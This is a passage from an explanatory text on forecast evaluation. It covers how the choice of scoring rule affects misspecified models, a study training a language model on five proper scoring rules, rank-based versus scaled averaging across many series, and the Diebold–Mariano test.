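A good compromise is to announce one score for the ranking and publish the others alongside it. If evaluators also publish the forecasts and outcomes, users can calculate their own losses.

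### Why a wrong model needs a different fit for each loss

In an example from Patton, the outcome is Y = X² + ε, where X follows N(1, 1) and ε is independent noise with mean zero. The forecaster knows X but wrongly assumes a straight line, α + βX. Patton fits the line with the family of losses he used for the inflation surveys, in which a positive *a* puts more weight on errors at high values and a negative *a* on errors at low values. The best line has

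α = 1 − 1/(1 − 2a)² and β = 2/(1 − 2a).

The intercept and slope are (0.75, 1) for a = −0.5, (0, 2) for a = 0 and (−3, 4) for a = 0.25. All three losses are consistent for the mean, so with the correct quadratic model they would lead to the same curve. A straight line can follow the curve only over part of its range, and the loss determines which part. The line crosses the curve at −0.5 and 1.5 for a = −0.5, at 0 and 2 for a = 0, and at 1 and 3 for a = 0.25.

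The table shows how much each line's expected loss exceeds the correct curve's, calculated from Patton's formulas. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Line | a = −0.5 | a = 0 (squared error) | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 + x | 0.63 | 3.06 | 16.3 |
| 2x | 1.98 | 2.00 | 11.1 |
| −3 + 4x | 130 | 7.00 | 6.87 |

Each line is best under the loss used to fit it. The steepest line does very badly at a = −0.5 because its predictions are far too low when X is small. At X = −1 it predicts −7, while the true mean is 1.

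A wrong model can have the same best fit under different losses. For example, if X had a mean of zero, a flat line would be best under all three losses.

Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study models fitted to a weighted sum of scores. Suppose a shop wants to know the variance of its daily sales, which have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. It uses a Poisson model, whose variance always equals its mean. If the shop fits the mean of sales by squared error, the model's variance is 2. If it fits the mean of squared sales instead, the variance is 2.37, which is closer to the truth. Any mixture of the two scores gives a variance in between, so the best weight on the score for the mean is zero. In their simulations, Hu and Kash often found that the best weight on one of the scores was zero, so equal weights were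 often not the best choice.

### When does fitting to the evaluation loss pay?

With limited data, training on the loss used for evaluation can give a worse forecast than training on another loss. Patton points out that an estimate with little noise and a slightly wrong target can beat a noisier one with the right target.

Suppose the driver has records of n past trips. She can fit to her own loss by taking the 90% quantile of those trips, or she can fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood and use its 90% quantile. If travel times follow N(40, 10²), the variance of her estimate is about 292/n with her own loss and 182/n with likelihood, so likelihood is better. Now suppose the true distribution isn't quite normal, and the likelihood estimate would be off by a minute however many trips she recorded. If the variances are about the same as before, her own loss is better only after about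 110 trips.

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, tested when it helps to train a model on the same score used to evaluate it. They simulated financial returns and forecast them using a model with normal shocks and volatility that depends only on the previous day. They fitted the model with each of six scores, using at least 1,000 days of returns, and evaluated every version on 5,000 later days. The table shows the censored likelihood score for the lowest 10% of returns, with the sign changed so that lower is better.

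| True process | Fitted by likelihood | Fitted to the lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| Very fat-tailed shocks | 0.568 | 0.520 |
| Moderately fat-tailed shocks | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Nearly normal shocks | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| Very fat-tailed shocks, model's mean fixed at zero | 0.568 | 0.565 |

In every row except the first, the model's volatility persistence is also wrong. Training on the loss used for evaluation made almost no difference when the model was correct. It helped a lot when the true tails were very fat, because the model could shift its center to follow the lower tail more closely.

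Fixing the mean at zero removed almost all of that gain because the model could no longer shift towards the tail that the score emphasized. Fitting it to the upper tail gave a lower-tail score of 0.564, slightly better than fitting it to the lower tail. Matching the training loss to the evaluation loss helps only if the model is wrong but flexible enough to improve where the loss puts the most weight.

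Fitting to the lower tail improved forecasts there but made them worse for other users. With very fat-tailed shocks, the version fitted to that tail had a CRPS of 2.120, against 1.248 for the version fitted by likelihood. Its score for the highest 10% of returns was also much worse, at 0.960 against 0.574. A risk manager might accept this trade-off, but a public forecaster probably shouldn't.

Martin and colleagues also found benefits from training on the evaluation loss when they used actual returns of the S&P 500 and an emerging-markets index. The benefits were slightly larger for single models than for weighted combinations of models. A combination is usually less wrong to begin with, so there is less to improve.

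### Training a language model on five scores

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) tested matching on a language model in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different strictly proper score, to give probabilities for yes-or-no news events. For every training question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored better than the average of the eight.

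Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two scores that weight users by the probability threshold at which they act. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, peaking at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 50%. They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on 965 others, with five answers per question. The table reverses the sign of the log score, so lower is better in every column.

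| Trained on | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The log-trained model has the best log score and the Brier-trained model has the best Brier score, as expected when the training loss matches the evaluation loss. But the two models differ by only 0.0005 in Brier score, while training on either score improved it by about 0.021. They differ by 0.0053 in log score, which training on either score improved by at least 0.040.

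Each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log-trained models did better on both scores, averaging 0.1651 on the Brier score against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models. Among the Brier-trained models alone, the Brier score ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the gap in the original runs. Using only one answer per question also changed the order, giving the Beta(2,8) model the best Brier and log scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either model does best on the score it was trained on.

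The other three models didn't win on their own scores in the main test. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third of the five, and the Beta(8,8) model came last. Training on Beta(8,8) may have given that model too little signal. Less than 1% of the score's weight is on thresholds below 20%, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%. This matters because only about 27% of the training questions had the answer yes, so low probabilities would often have been appropriate. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for all five scores, and other settings might have suited some of them better.

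A statistical model of the errors indicated that, across all three seeds, log-trained forecasts had less random noise and Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes. If that holds elsewhere, Brier training may suit users who can average several forecasts, because averaging reduces noise but can't add information.

### Averaging over series of different size

Evaluators often compare models on thousands of series, such as the sales of every product in a shop. If they average the raw CRPS, products with large and variable sales dominate the average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled CRPS that corrects for this. Many evaluators instead rank the models on each series and average the ranks.

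Corani, Damato and colleagues showed in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (June 2026) that choosing a model by ranks can lead to the wrong choice. They simulated 100,000 short series from N(0, 1) and compared the true distribution with N(0, 0.85²), which is too narrow. The table shows how often the narrow forecast scored better than the true one on the quantile loss at level 0.99.

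| Observations per series | Series on which the narrow forecast won |
|---|---|
| 4 | 91% |
| 28 | 58% |
| 100 | 37% |

The true 99% quantile is 2.33 and the narrow forecast's is 1.98. Whenever all the outcomes are below 1.98, the narrow forecast has the lower loss, because its quantile is closer to them. With four observations, this happens in 91% of series. In the others, the narrow forecast's loss can be much higher than the true distribution's. The average loss reflects the size of these differences, and it was lower for the true distribution at all three lengths.

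Medians, win rates and relative scores have the same weakness. Relative scores divide each model's loss by that of a reference model before averaging. With four observations, the narrow forecast had the better relative score even under the CRPS.

Corani and colleagues found the same conflict in the M5 competition data, which contain daily sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store. They compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial one, which allows for larger jumps in sales. For the 99.5% quantile, average ranks favored the Poisson model at every test length up to 28 days, while average scaled losses always favored the negative binomial. The scaled losses are more credible because few series contain an extreme day in such a short test. For the 75% quantile, both averages favored the Poisson model, so even with scaled losses alone, the better model depended on which quantile the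 loss evaluated.

The choice of model was the same under three ways of scaling the errors, all based on the training data. Scaling still affects how much each product counts, because dividing by a product's typical sales gives small and large products more equal weight. A shop that wants to reduce its total losses should convert the errors to money instead.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

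Even a correctly averaged score can differ between two equally good forecasters by chance. Evaluators usually check this with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each occasion t, take the difference between the two scores,

d_t = S(p_t, y_t) − S(q_t, y_t),

and divide the average difference d̄ by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n).

For one-step-ahead forecasts, V is usually the variance of d_t. Forecasts made h steps ahead overlap, so their score differences can be correlated, and V then also includes twice the covariances between differences up to h − 1 steps apart. If the forecasters are equally good on average and the record is long, DM roughly follows N(0, 1), so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

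A significant result applies only to the score used in the test. The difference in log score averages 0.49 in favor of the wide forecast, with a standard deviation of 2.65. The difference in CRPS averages 0.046 in favor of the narrow forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.28. After 100 independent days, the DM statistic would typically be about 1.8 on the log score and 1.6 on the CRPS, so neither difference would be significant. After 400 days, it would typically be about 3.7 and 3.3, so the wide forecast would be significantly better on the log score and the narrow forecast significantly better on the CRPS.

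Some losses need less data than others to detect differences between forecasts. Gneiting cites a recommendation to judge volatility forecasts by QLIKE rather than squared error for this reason. But when two forecasts are both flawed, the two losses can rank them differently, so QLIKE's greater sensitivity doesn't help a user whose loss is squared error.

The test also accounts only for noise in the sample of outcomes. In the language-model experiment, Turtel and colleagues resampled the test questions and found, with 95% confidence, that Brier training improved the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.031. That interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, which were large enough to reverse the ranking of the log-trained and Brier-trained models.

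With very large data sets, by contrast, Corani and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test tends to reject equality even when the difference is small. They suggest deciding how small a difference is negligible, and this threshold is easier to set in the user's own units. If people can insure against an event at prices spread evenly between zero and the full loss, an improvement in the Brier score reduces their average loss by half as much. The gap of 0.0005 between the two language models would then be worth about 25 cents for every $1,000 at risk.
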